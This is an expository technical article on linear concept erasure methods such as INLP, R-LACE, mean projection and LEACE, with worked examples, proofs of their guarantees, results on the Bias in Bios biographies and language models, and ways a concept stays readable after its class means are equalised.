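# Limits of linear concept erasure when concepts lie on curved or cyclic manifolds

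## Representations, probes and the idea of erasing a concept

Concept erasure methods edit the vectors that a neural network computes between input and output, so that a chosen property of the input can no longer be predicted from them. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) gives the example of vectors that describe laptops. After colour is erased, the vectors should no longer help predict whether a laptop is grey, silver, black or white, but they should be as useful as before for predicting its manufacturer. Linear concept erasure protects only against predictors that take a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, but it takes little compute and its guarantees can be proved. The restriction to weighted sums matters because language models represent some concepts on circles and other curves, where a weighted sum captures only part of the information about the concept.

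### Representations and concept labels

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, for each token (a word or a piece of one). This list is the representation, or activation, written h below. A concept label is the variable that someone wants to predict from h or remove from it, such as the gender of the person described or the day of the week mentioned.

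How a concept is labelled can strongly affect how accurately a linear probe detects it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about how a network represents a concept is well defined only for a specified model, layer, concept definition and dataset. One of their examples is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes on its activations told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same boards as "my stones" and "your stones", accuracy on the same network reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A day of the week can likewise be coded as seven categories, as a number from one to seven, or as weekend against working day, and the choice determines what an eraser removes.

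### Probes

To find out whether a representation contains a concept, researchers train a probe. They run labelled inputs through the trained model, store the activations at one layer, and fit a small separate predictor that maps those activations to the labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out this procedure formally and reviews what can go wrong with it. Researchers judge the probe by its accuracy on examples it did not see in training, compared with guessing. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear classifiers as probes and kept the probe's training from altering the network. They also noted that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and if a linear probe fails despite plenty of data, poor optimisation is probably not the cause.

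The probes that matter here all compute a score s = w·φ(h) + b. The function φ, which differs between families of probes, turns the representation h into features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. A positive score means that the probe detects the concept. If a label has several values, the probe computes one score for each.

A linear probe uses the representation itself, φ(h) = h, and separates the classes with a flat boundary. A quadratic probe adds every product of two coordinates, hᵢhⱼ, which lets the boundary curve into an ellipse or a hyperbola. A kernel probe computes the similarity between the new representation and each training example, then adds these similarities up with learned weights, without computing features explicitly. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that every such similarity function, or kernel, is equivalent to a dot product between features. For vectors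 with two coordinates, the polynomial kernel of degree two corresponds to six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. A quadratic probe can therefore be written as a kernel probe. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe learns its features from the data. The non-linear probes for harmfulness and dishonesty in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) use the simplest such features, φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where the matrix E and the vector e are learned in training and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. However, the training problem is no longer convex, so an MLP probe can fail because its training went badly.

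On unedited activations, more flexible probes often do little better than linear ones. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. On a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall, the linear probe scored 88.03, a quadratic one 88.79 and an MLP 88.49. A linear predictor therefore suffices while the activations are intact. But a concept may also be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect, and the comparison does not test what remains once the linearly detectable form is removed.

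Belinkov reports two opposed answers to the question of how strong a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising, and found that non-linear probes did well on these too. A strong probe's high accuracy may therefore be due more to the probe than to the network. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the most complex probe available should be used to estimate how much information a representation holds. The second answer is better suited to checking an eraser, because the claim that a concept is gone covers every predictor in some family, and the failure of a weak probe is little evidence that strong ones would fail. Hewitt and Liang's concern is still a reason to run a control, such as the same probe with shuffled labels.

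### Means, covariances and information: an example

Four quantities recur in the theory of erasure, and a toy dataset illustrates all of them. The dataset has four equally likely inputs, each with a label z that is 0 or 1 and a representation with two coordinates.

| Input | Label z | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The class mean is the average representation of the inputs that share a label. It is (1, 0) for z = 0 and (3, 0) for z = 1. The mean over all four inputs is (2, 0).

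The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of h₁ and h₂ is −0.5 − 2 × 0 = −0.5. The cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance of each coordinate of the representation with each coordinate of the label. The label here has one coordinate, so the matrix is a single column with entries 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 for h₁ and 0 for h₂.

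The cross-covariance entry for h₁ equals the share of inputs with z = 1 times their mean minus the overall mean, or 0.5 × (3 − 2). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, proves more generally that for labels with any number of categories, each coded by its own 0/1 indicator, the cross-covariance is zero exactly when all the class means are equal.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The label z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its initial uncertainty is one bit. The first coordinate, h₁, determines z when h₁ is 0 or 4. Half the time h₁ is 2, and both labels remain equally likely. The mutual information between h₁ and z is therefore half a bit. The second coordinate, h₂, always determines z, because h₂ is 1 or −1 only when z = 0 and is 0 only when z = 1, so the mutual information between h₂ and z is one bit.

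So h₂, the coordinate with no covariance, is the more informative of the two. If we delete h₁, a logistic regression fitted to h₂ will have a weight of zero, but a quadratic probe can use h₂² to classify all four inputs correctly. Zero covariance is a much weaker condition than zero mutual information, which is equivalent to statistical independence.

Nobody can compute mutual information directly from a finite dataset when representations have thousands of coordinates, so researchers use probes instead. The information that a restricted family of probes can extract is a lower bound on the mutual information, and this bound may be loose if the family poorly matches the way the network encodes the concept.

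### Why people erase concepts

The oldest motive for erasing a concept is fairness. A classifier that sorts job applicants cannot use gender if its inputs contain no information about it. Another motive is privacy. A firm that shares vectors computed from its customers' messages may want to prevent the recipients from inferring a customer's medical condition.

Interpretability researchers erase concepts for a different reason, to test whether a model uses them. As Belinkov stresses, a successful probe shows that a representation correlates with a property but leaves open whether the model uses that property. Removing the property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes is a more direct test. Researchers have done this with parts of speech and call the method amnesic probing. The test works only if the eraser removes the property thoroughly and disturbs little else.

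In AI safety, developers already probe activations for signs of harmful requests or dishonesty, and erasure could offer a way to stop a model from acting on a concept at all. This is the most demanding use of erasure, because the rest of the network, which is nonlinear, must be unable to recover the concept from the activations.

### The Bias in Bios data

Most erasure methods have been tested on *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). Because the first sentence states the occupation, they removed it and used a classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. They took gender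 from the pronouns, which gives only two categories and, as they acknowledge, leaves some people out.

A biased classifier can reduce women's share of the candidates a recruiter sees. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple classifier based on word occurrence recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool in which only 11.6% were women.

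Deleting words is not enough to erase gender from text. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", then trained new classifiers to predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A classifier based on word occurrence reached 65.5% accuracy, against 50% for chance. A neural network, which relied on words such as "husband" and "mother", reached 68.2%. So many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

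Erasure edits the vector instead of the text. Researchers usually pass each biography through a language model such as BERT and erase gender from the resulting vector. They then train one probe to predict gender, which should fail, and another to predict profession, which should succeed.

Erasing gender conflicts slightly with preserving occupation, because professions are unevenly split by gender. According to *TaCo* (2023), a person's occupation alone is enough to guess their gender with 62% accuracy in these data. If an eraser leaves occupation perfectly readable, the best gender predictor will still be at least that accurate. Leakage, meaning how well a probe still predicts the concept after erasure, should therefore be compared with a baseline suited to the sample. Probe accuracy of 62% would be a clear failure on the balanced sample, even though it would be unremarkable on the full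 data.

### Manifolds and the space they span

In the Bias in Bios dataset, gender has two values, so its two class means lie on a single line. Other concepts can take a continuous range of values. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats a concept as a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a plane or sphere for location. If the network assigns each value its own point in representation space, and that point varies continuously with the value, the points form a manifold. This manifold is a curve when the values form an interval and a loop when they form a circle.

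Actual representations scatter around the manifold because each also encodes everything else in the text. In Modell's account, each representation is the sum of a contribution from the concept and one from the rest of the text. If the rest of the text is statistically independent of the concept, averaging over many inputs with the same concept value cancels the scatter, and the resulting class means trace the manifold up to a constant shift.

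A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. This is easy to confuse with the dimension of its linear span, which is the smallest flat subspace that contains it. (For simplicity, assume that the overall mean is at the origin.) *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) draws the same contrast between the number of degrees of freedom that describe data locally and the single global rank that principal component analysis, the standard linear method, assigns to them.

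Points on the unit circle have the form (cos θ, sin θ). The angle θ alone fixes a point's position, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one, but the circle spans a plane. A helix, (cos θ, sin θ, cθ) with c ≠ 0, also has intrinsic dimension one but spans three dimensions.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that a network uses more dimensions for a concept than the concept needs because this makes later computation easier. Suppose the concept is a number z between 0 and 1. If later layers need to recover only z by a weighted sum, a gentle arc is enough. If they also need z², z³ and so on, the curve must bend into a further dimension for each power. The extra bends let linear operations, which make up much of a network's arithmetic, compute more functions of the concept. This explanation is a working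 hypothesis, but it accounts for curves that wind through more dimensions than their topology requires.

The word "linear" is confusing here because it has two senses. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. Later evidence from Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, suggests that the days are seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues call such a representation linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace is not a line. The difference matters for erasure because deleting the whole plane of a circle moves every point to the centre, whereas deleting one direction in the plane flattens the circle into a line segment, on which most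 positions coincide with one other and many remain far apart.

Linear erasers such as *LEACE* provably stop every linear predictor from beating a constant guess at the concept on the edited representations, as long as predictions are scored with a convex loss. This guarantee covers only linear predictors, so it may not mean that a concept lying on a curve has been erased.

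## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

A linear eraser multiplies every representation by one fixed matrix and usually adds a constant vector. The matrix removes some directions of the space and leaves the rest. Methods proposed between 2016 and 2023 differ mainly in which directions they remove and how many. For a binary concept such as gender, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to prevent every linear predictor from recovering the concept, although an influential earlier method removed hundreds.

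### Projecting out a direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In a popular set of 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". To find a gender direction, they took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to extract the direction that accounted for most of the differences within pairs.

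Let g be this direction, scaled to length one. For a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced the vector h with

h′ = h − (g·h)g.

The dot product g·h measures how far h extends along g, and subtracting that much of g from h leaves a vector perpendicular to g. This operation is an orthogonal projection, and most later methods reuse it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescaled the result to length one and adjusted gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words in each pair were equally far from every neutral word.

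The weak point is the choice of pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed ten such hand-picked difference directions from GloVe, another set of word vectors, and a linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words 80.7% of the time. Removing ten directions learned from labelled data instead reduced accuracy to 54.4%.

### INLP

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) learns which directions to remove by fitting a series of linear classifiers. It first fits a classifier with weight vector w to predict the label, then removes the component along w from every representation h. This makes w·h zero, so the classifier gives every input the same score. But a new classifier, trained on the edited representations, may still predict the label using different weights. INLP therefore repeats the process until no new classifier does better than guessing the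 majority class. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Each round removes one dimension when the label is binary, and up to k dimensions when the label has k classes.

On GloVe, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%. For the BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. They warned that their method hides a concept only if the representations go directly into a linear classifier.

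### Why INLP removes more than it needs to

The weight vector that best predicts a label usually points in a different direction from the difference between the class means. One example is a dataset of four equally likely points, which *LEACE* uses for another purpose. The label z and the first coordinate h₁ are independent, and each is −1 or 1. The second coordinate is their sum, h₂ = h₁ + z.

| (h₁, h₂) | z | After one INLP round | After mean projection | After LEACE |
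|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

A classifier can recover z exactly by computing h₂ − h₁, so its weight vector is (−1, 1). Although h₁ alone carries no information about z, it gets a large weight because it cancels the part of h₂ that is unrelated to z. INLP projects out the direction (−1, 1), which moves all four points onto the diagonal. The class means are then (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a threshold still classifies three of the four points correctly, so INLP must run again. The second round removes the diagonal, which moves every point to the origin.

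None of this was necessary, because the original class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Deleting h₂ makes them equal in one step and leaves h₁ unchanged.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, state the point in general for linear regression. Let the rows of X be the representations and y the labels, both mean-centered. INLP first removes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction that must be removed is Xᵀy, the covariance of the representations with the label. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations between coordinates, which helps prediction but turns the weight vector away from the direction in which the classes differ.

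In real representations, the coordinates that receive weight for this reason may encode other concepts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a trained probe gave non-zero weight to other features even in a set-up that strongly favoured learning only the concept's own features. Projecting along the probe's weights then damages those other features too.

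### R-LACE, mean projection and SAL

Three methods from 2022 find the right direction more directly. R-LACE, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats erasure as a game between a predictor and an eraser. The predictor chooses weights θ to make its loss small. The eraser chooses an orthogonal projection P that removes k dimensions, and tries to make the loss large:

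min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Phₙ).

For linear regression, this game has an exact solution, which is to project out the direction Xᵀy. Classification has no such formula, and the search is difficult because the set of projection matrices is not convex. The algorithm therefore searches the smallest convex set that contains these matrices, alternating between gradient steps that improve the predictor and gradient steps that improve the eraser.

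Removing one direction with R-LACE was enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender from BERT representations of biographies. Its accuracy fell from 99.32% to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the majority gender, and accuracy at predicting profession barely changed, from 79.14% to 78.86%. After one round of INLP, gender accuracy was still 98.98%. About 100 rounds lowered it to 53.21%, but by then profession accuracy had dropped to 71.94%. The earlier conclusion that gender fills dozens or hundreds of directions was therefore a product of using INLP, at least for linear classifiers.

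Mean projection is simpler still. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, remove the component of each vector that lies along the difference between two class means. With n classes, n − 1 such projections make all the means equal. They point out that a support vector machine, the classifier INLP usually relies on, has a boundary that depends mainly on the outermost points of each class. A mean depends on every point, though a few extreme ones can shift it. A higher-dimensional version of the median would resist such outliers, but it takes too much computation for vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

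On GloVe word vectors, one mean projection removed as much gender information as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP had also appeared to improve the vectors, raising the correlation between their similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with random projections, they saw the same improvement as with INLP, so the gain came from losing dimensions and had little to do with gender.

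*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix. The decomposition orders perpendicular directions by how strongly they covary with the label, and SAL projects out the first few. For a binary label coded as a single number, SAL is equivalent to mean projection.

### The theorem behind LEACE

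These methods worked well, but nobody had proved that equal class means protect against all linear predictors. Part of the difficulty lay in the definition of success. The INLP paper called a concept guarded if no linear classifier had better accuracy than a majority guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) replaced accuracy with information, so that a concept is guarded if a linear classifier gains almost nothing over one that ignores the representation and predicts each label in proportion to its frequency. *LEACE* generalises this to any convex loss and proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

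1. The representations linearly guard the label: no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
2. All class means are equal.
3. The cross-covariance of representation and label is zero.

The step from equal means to guardedness takes only a few lines. Consider any linear predictor η(h) = Vh + b, where V is a matrix of weights, and any loss L that is convex in the prediction. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Applied to the inputs of a single class z, whose mean is μ_z, it gives

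E[L(η(h), z) | z] ≥ L(E[η(h) | z], z) = L(Vμ_z + b, z).

The equality holds because a linear predictor's average output is its output at the average input. If every class mean equals the overall mean μ, the right-hand side becomes L(Vμ + b, z) for every class, which is the loss of a predictor that always outputs Vμ + b. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant, and so no better than the best constant.

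The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. A nonlinear predictor's average output generally differs from its output at the average input, so that average can still differ between classes with equal means. Researchers have recovered erased concepts with such predictors. An extension, quadratic LEACE, equalises the classes' covariances as well as their means.

The converse follows from the slope of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The best constant predictor has zero weights and assigns each class its frequency p_z. At this predictor, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class z is p_z(μ − μ_z). If a class mean differs from the overall mean, the slope is not zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss. This slope is the negative of the cross-covariance for class z, so the third condition is equivalent to the second.

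Equal class means also ensure that every linear predictor has the same average output for every class, a property known in the fairness literature as statistical parity. The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose two classes are equally large, and a single coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often, in one class and always 0 in the other. Both class means are 0, so no linear predictor that uses this coordinate can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies three quarters of the inputs correctly. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in the INLP paper that gender may be guarded across all biographies and still be linearly readable within the nurses' biographies alone.

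The theorem tells us exactly which linear edits succeed. Write Σ_hz for the cross-covariance matrix. If an eraser maps h to Ah + b, the new cross-covariance is AΣ_hz, so the edit guards the label if and only if A sends every column of Σ_hz to zero. The number of dimensions it must remove is the rank of Σ_hz. For k classes the rank is at most k − 1, because the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighted by class frequency, add up to zero. A binary label therefore costs a single dimension, however many coordinates the network spreads it over. Days of the week coded as seven categories cost at most six, while a label that consists of one number costs at most one. (For labels that take continuous values, the guarantee holds only for squared error.)

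Mean projection satisfies this condition, as does SAL if it removes as many directions as the rank requires, so both methods provided the guarantee before it was proved.

### The LEACE formula

Many matrices send Σ_hz to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, selects the one that moves the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and the edited vectors. It has a closed form:

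r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean μ from h. The matrix W, which is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of h, then whitens the result by rescaling and mixing the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. Next, P projects orthogonally onto the span of the columns of WΣ_hz, which are the directions in the whitened space that covary with the label. Finally, W⁺ undoes the whitening. This gives the part of h to be removed, in the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from h.

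For the four points in the table, the mean is zero and the covariance matrix of h has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse square root W has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. The cross-covariance is (0, 1), since only h₂ covaries with the label, and whitening turns it into (−1, 2)/√5, a vector of length one. Whitening moves the point (1, 2) to (1, 3)/√5. Its component along (−1, 2)/√5 has length (−1 + 6)/5 = 1, so P maps the whitened point to (−1, 2)/√5, and undoing the whitening gives (0, 1). LEACE subtracts this from the original point and returns (1, 1). The same steps also take (1, 0), which has the opposite label, to (1, 1).

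For a binary label the formula simplifies, and the result ties the earlier methods together. Let c be the difference between the class means and β the weights of the best linear regression of the label on h. Then

r(h) = h − [β·(h − μ)/(β·c)] c.

INLP removes the component of h along β, and mean projection removes the component along c. LEACE uses β to compute how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along c. In the example, β is (−1, 1) and c is parallel to (0, 1), so LEACE subtracts h₂ − h₁ from the second coordinate.

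Mean projection and LEACE both move points vertically in this example, because the condition AΣ_hz = 0 fixes the direction of movement but not the line on which the points land. Mean projection moves them to the horizontal axis, at right angles to their path, and so discards h₂. LEACE moves them to the diagonal, which makes it an oblique projection because their path is not perpendicular to that line. The diagonal is the better target because it keeps the part of h₂ that h₁ predicts, which is unrelated to the label. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE, 2 for mean projection, and 3 for INLP, which sends every point to the origin.

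An orthogonal projection is the smallest edit that moves points onto a given subspace, but erasure also lets us choose the subspace, and choosing it well reduces the edit more than projecting orthogonally does. LEACE remains optimal for any other distance defined by an inner product.

An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as it does when (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). When LEACE was applied at many layers in succession, this sometimes made the representations grow until the computation broke down. The remedy was to use a weighted average of LEACE's matrix and SAL's orthogonal projection, with just enough weight on SAL's to stop the total variance from increasing. This keeps the guarantee because any weighted average of two matrices that send Σ_hz to zero also sends it to zero.

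*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an eraser that removes the same directions as LEACE but chooses the landing subspace so that the representations' covariance with a second label, such as profession, is unchanged. The paper also proves that if two erasers remove the same directions, new linear classifiers trained without regularisation on their edited representations make identical predictions. LEACE's smaller edit therefore matters mostly when the rest of the network stays frozen.

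LEACE also covers a common way of controlling language models called activation steering. Developers compute the difference between a model's average activations with and without a concept, then add or remove this vector while the model runs. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing a representation's component along the vector is LEACE when representations have zero mean and are white. Real activations are not white, and for them, removing the component along a vector of length one is mean projection, which still guards the concept but changes the activations more than necessary.

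### What LEACE did to language models

The first test of LEACE, in 2023, used biographies labeled by gender and profession. After LEACE was applied to BERT's final-layer representations, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. R-LACE came close to the same result on gender but took roughly a hundred times as long.

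LEACE initially reduced the true-positive-rate gap, the usual measure of fairness, from 0.198 to 0.084. This gap is the difference between the shares of men and women in a profession whom the classifier recognises, combined over all 28 professions. When the profession classifier was refitted to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the theorem, because linear guardedness equalises the average scores of all men and all women, whereas the gap depends on who is recognised within each profession, where men's and women's average scores may still differ.

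A second experiment used amnesic probing to measure how much BERT relies on parts of speech when it predicts words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than a majority guess afterwards. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. The damage from INLP is hard to attribute to the missing tags because it deleted hundreds of dimensions.

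Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this suspicion with a control. They erased syntactic dependency labels, which describe how the words of a sentence depend on one another, and compared the drop in BERT's word-prediction accuracy with the drop from an equal number of random projections. INLP needed 779 projections and lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 8.74%. But 779 random projections lowered it further, to 4.67%, so the INLP result is no evidence that BERT uses syntax. LEACE, with 41 projections, lowered accuracy to 86.82%, against 93.71% for its random control, and that difference can be attributed to syntax with much more confidence. Mean projection lowered accuracy to 79.49%, as expected of an eraser that removes the same information with a larger edit.

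Because LEACE changes representations so little, it can be applied at every layer of a network, a procedure that *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The erasers must be fitted in order, because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, and erasers fitted to the unedited network would no longer match the data they receive. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited representations to the second layer, fits the next eraser there, and continues to the last layer.

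The experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. The table shows prediction error for four of them, in bits per byte of text. The random control removes the same number of random directions at each layer. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
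|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random edits did almost nothing, while scrubbing parts of speech did a lot of harm, which is good evidence that these models depend on linearly readable part-of-speech information. How much they depend on it is less clear. SAL removes the same directions as LEACE but did far more damage, so the size of the effect depends on the eraser as well as the concept. This applies to LEACE too, because scrubbing left Pythia 12B with a higher error than a predictor that ignores context entirely, and losing parts of speech alone should not make a model worse than that.

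## What remains readable when class means are equal

When class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant predictor, but the concept can still be read in other ways, whatever its shape in representation space. A threshold on a linear score can still separate the classes better than chance, as can a product of two coordinates, a classifier stacked on another classifier, or a linear probe restricted to one part of the data. The means are also exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser.

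### Thresholds and accuracy

Suppose that after erasure a single coordinate x takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in class A, and 1, 1 and −2 in class B. Both means are 0, so x linearly guards the label. Yet the rule "B if x is positive" correctly classifies four of the six inputs.

A convex loss does not reward this rule because its large errors add more loss than its small successes remove. In a logistic regression with score wx, four inputs lie on the correct side at distance w, and the other two lie on the wrong side at distance 2w. With w = 1 the average loss is 0.918, against 0.693 for a constant guess, and even with w = 0.1 it is 0.696. Training therefore shrinks w to zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe trained to optimality on LEACE's own fitting data always outputs a constant on that data. The probe's chance-level result follows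 from the theorem and is not evidence that thresholds also fail.

In fairness research, statistical parity usually means that a classifier accepts the same share of each group, but the definition in Appendix C of *LEACE* concerns only the average score before any cut-off. In the example above, the average score is 0 in both classes, yet a classifier that accepts positive scores accepts one third of class A and two thirds of class B. LEACE therefore does not guarantee equal acceptance rates when an employer shortlists everyone above a cut-off.

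Guaranteeing equal acceptance rates requires a limit on how accurately any linear classifier can predict the class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that, for two equally common classes, if no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy by more than ε, then the acceptance rates of any linear classifier differ by at most 2ε between the classes. In the example, ε is at least 1/6 and the rates differ by 1/3.

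No eraser can bring ε to zero without removing the concept completely. A threshold on a linear score cuts the space into two half-spaces. If the classifier predicts class B on the half-space H, its accuracy is

½ + ½ [P(h in H | B) − P(h in H | A)].

If no threshold beats 50%, the bracket is never positive. It is never negative either, because the opposite half-space would then give a positive one. Both classes therefore assign the same probability to every half-space. Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that these probabilities determine a distribution completely, a result for which *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem* (2016) gives a short argument. So the two classes have identical distributions, and the representation is statistically independent of the label. (If the classes are unequal in size, the argument needs them reweighted to be equal. Otherwise a constant guess of the majority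 class can be unbeatable even though the distributions differ.)

Perfect protection against thresholded linear scores is therefore equivalent to nonlinear guardedness. Linear erasure is easy because it requires only equal class means, a weaker condition, so some threshold will usually remain informative, though perhaps only slightly.

### Products of coordinates

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be the sign of x₁x₂. The positive class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative class of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are at the origin, so the cross-covariance with the label is zero and LEACE leaves every point unchanged.

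A quadratic probe can use the product x₁x₂ to classify every point correctly. A linear threshold also does fairly well, as the Cramér–Wold theorem implies some threshold must. The rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" labels only (1, 1) as positive and is right for three of the four points.

In this example, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative one. An eraser that equalises covariances as well as means would handle this case, but it fails on a similar one. If we add a third independent coordinate and make the label the sign of x₁x₂x₃, any two coordinates are independent within each class. The classes then have the same means and covariances, so no quadratic probe can lower a convex loss, but a cubic probe can predict the label perfectly. More generally, if the label is the sign of the product of d such coordinates, the product of any fewer than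 d of them has the same average in both classes, while the product of all d gives the label.

### Stacked classifiers

A pipeline can also contain a nonlinear step when all its parts look linear. Suppose a firm erases gender from the vectors of job applicants' biographies, trains a linear classifier to predict profession from the edited vectors, and passes on only the predicted profession. A second linear classifier is then used to predict gender from that profession.

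*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* analyses this situation for log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities with a logistic or softmax function. Under log-linear guardedness, any such model gains less than some small ε of information about the concept.

When there are only two professions, the profession classifier thresholds a single linear score. The second classifier receives only this binary output, which it can copy, reverse or ignore. The whole pipeline is therefore equivalent to one thresholded linear classifier on the representation, and it cannot gain more than ε if no such classifier can.

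This theorem assumes more than equal class means. It requires protection against predictors that output only two probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. For these predictors, a gain in information is proportional to a gain in accuracy. The six-point example does not meet this requirement. Even though x is linearly guarded, a binary classifier that thresholds x at zero outputs a label that matches the concept two-thirds of the time. If the requirement held exactly for equally common classes, the Cramér–Wold theorem would make the representation independent of the concept, and no pipeline could leak anything. The binary result is therefore useful mainly when some leakage remains, because it shows that the pipeline cannot amplify it.

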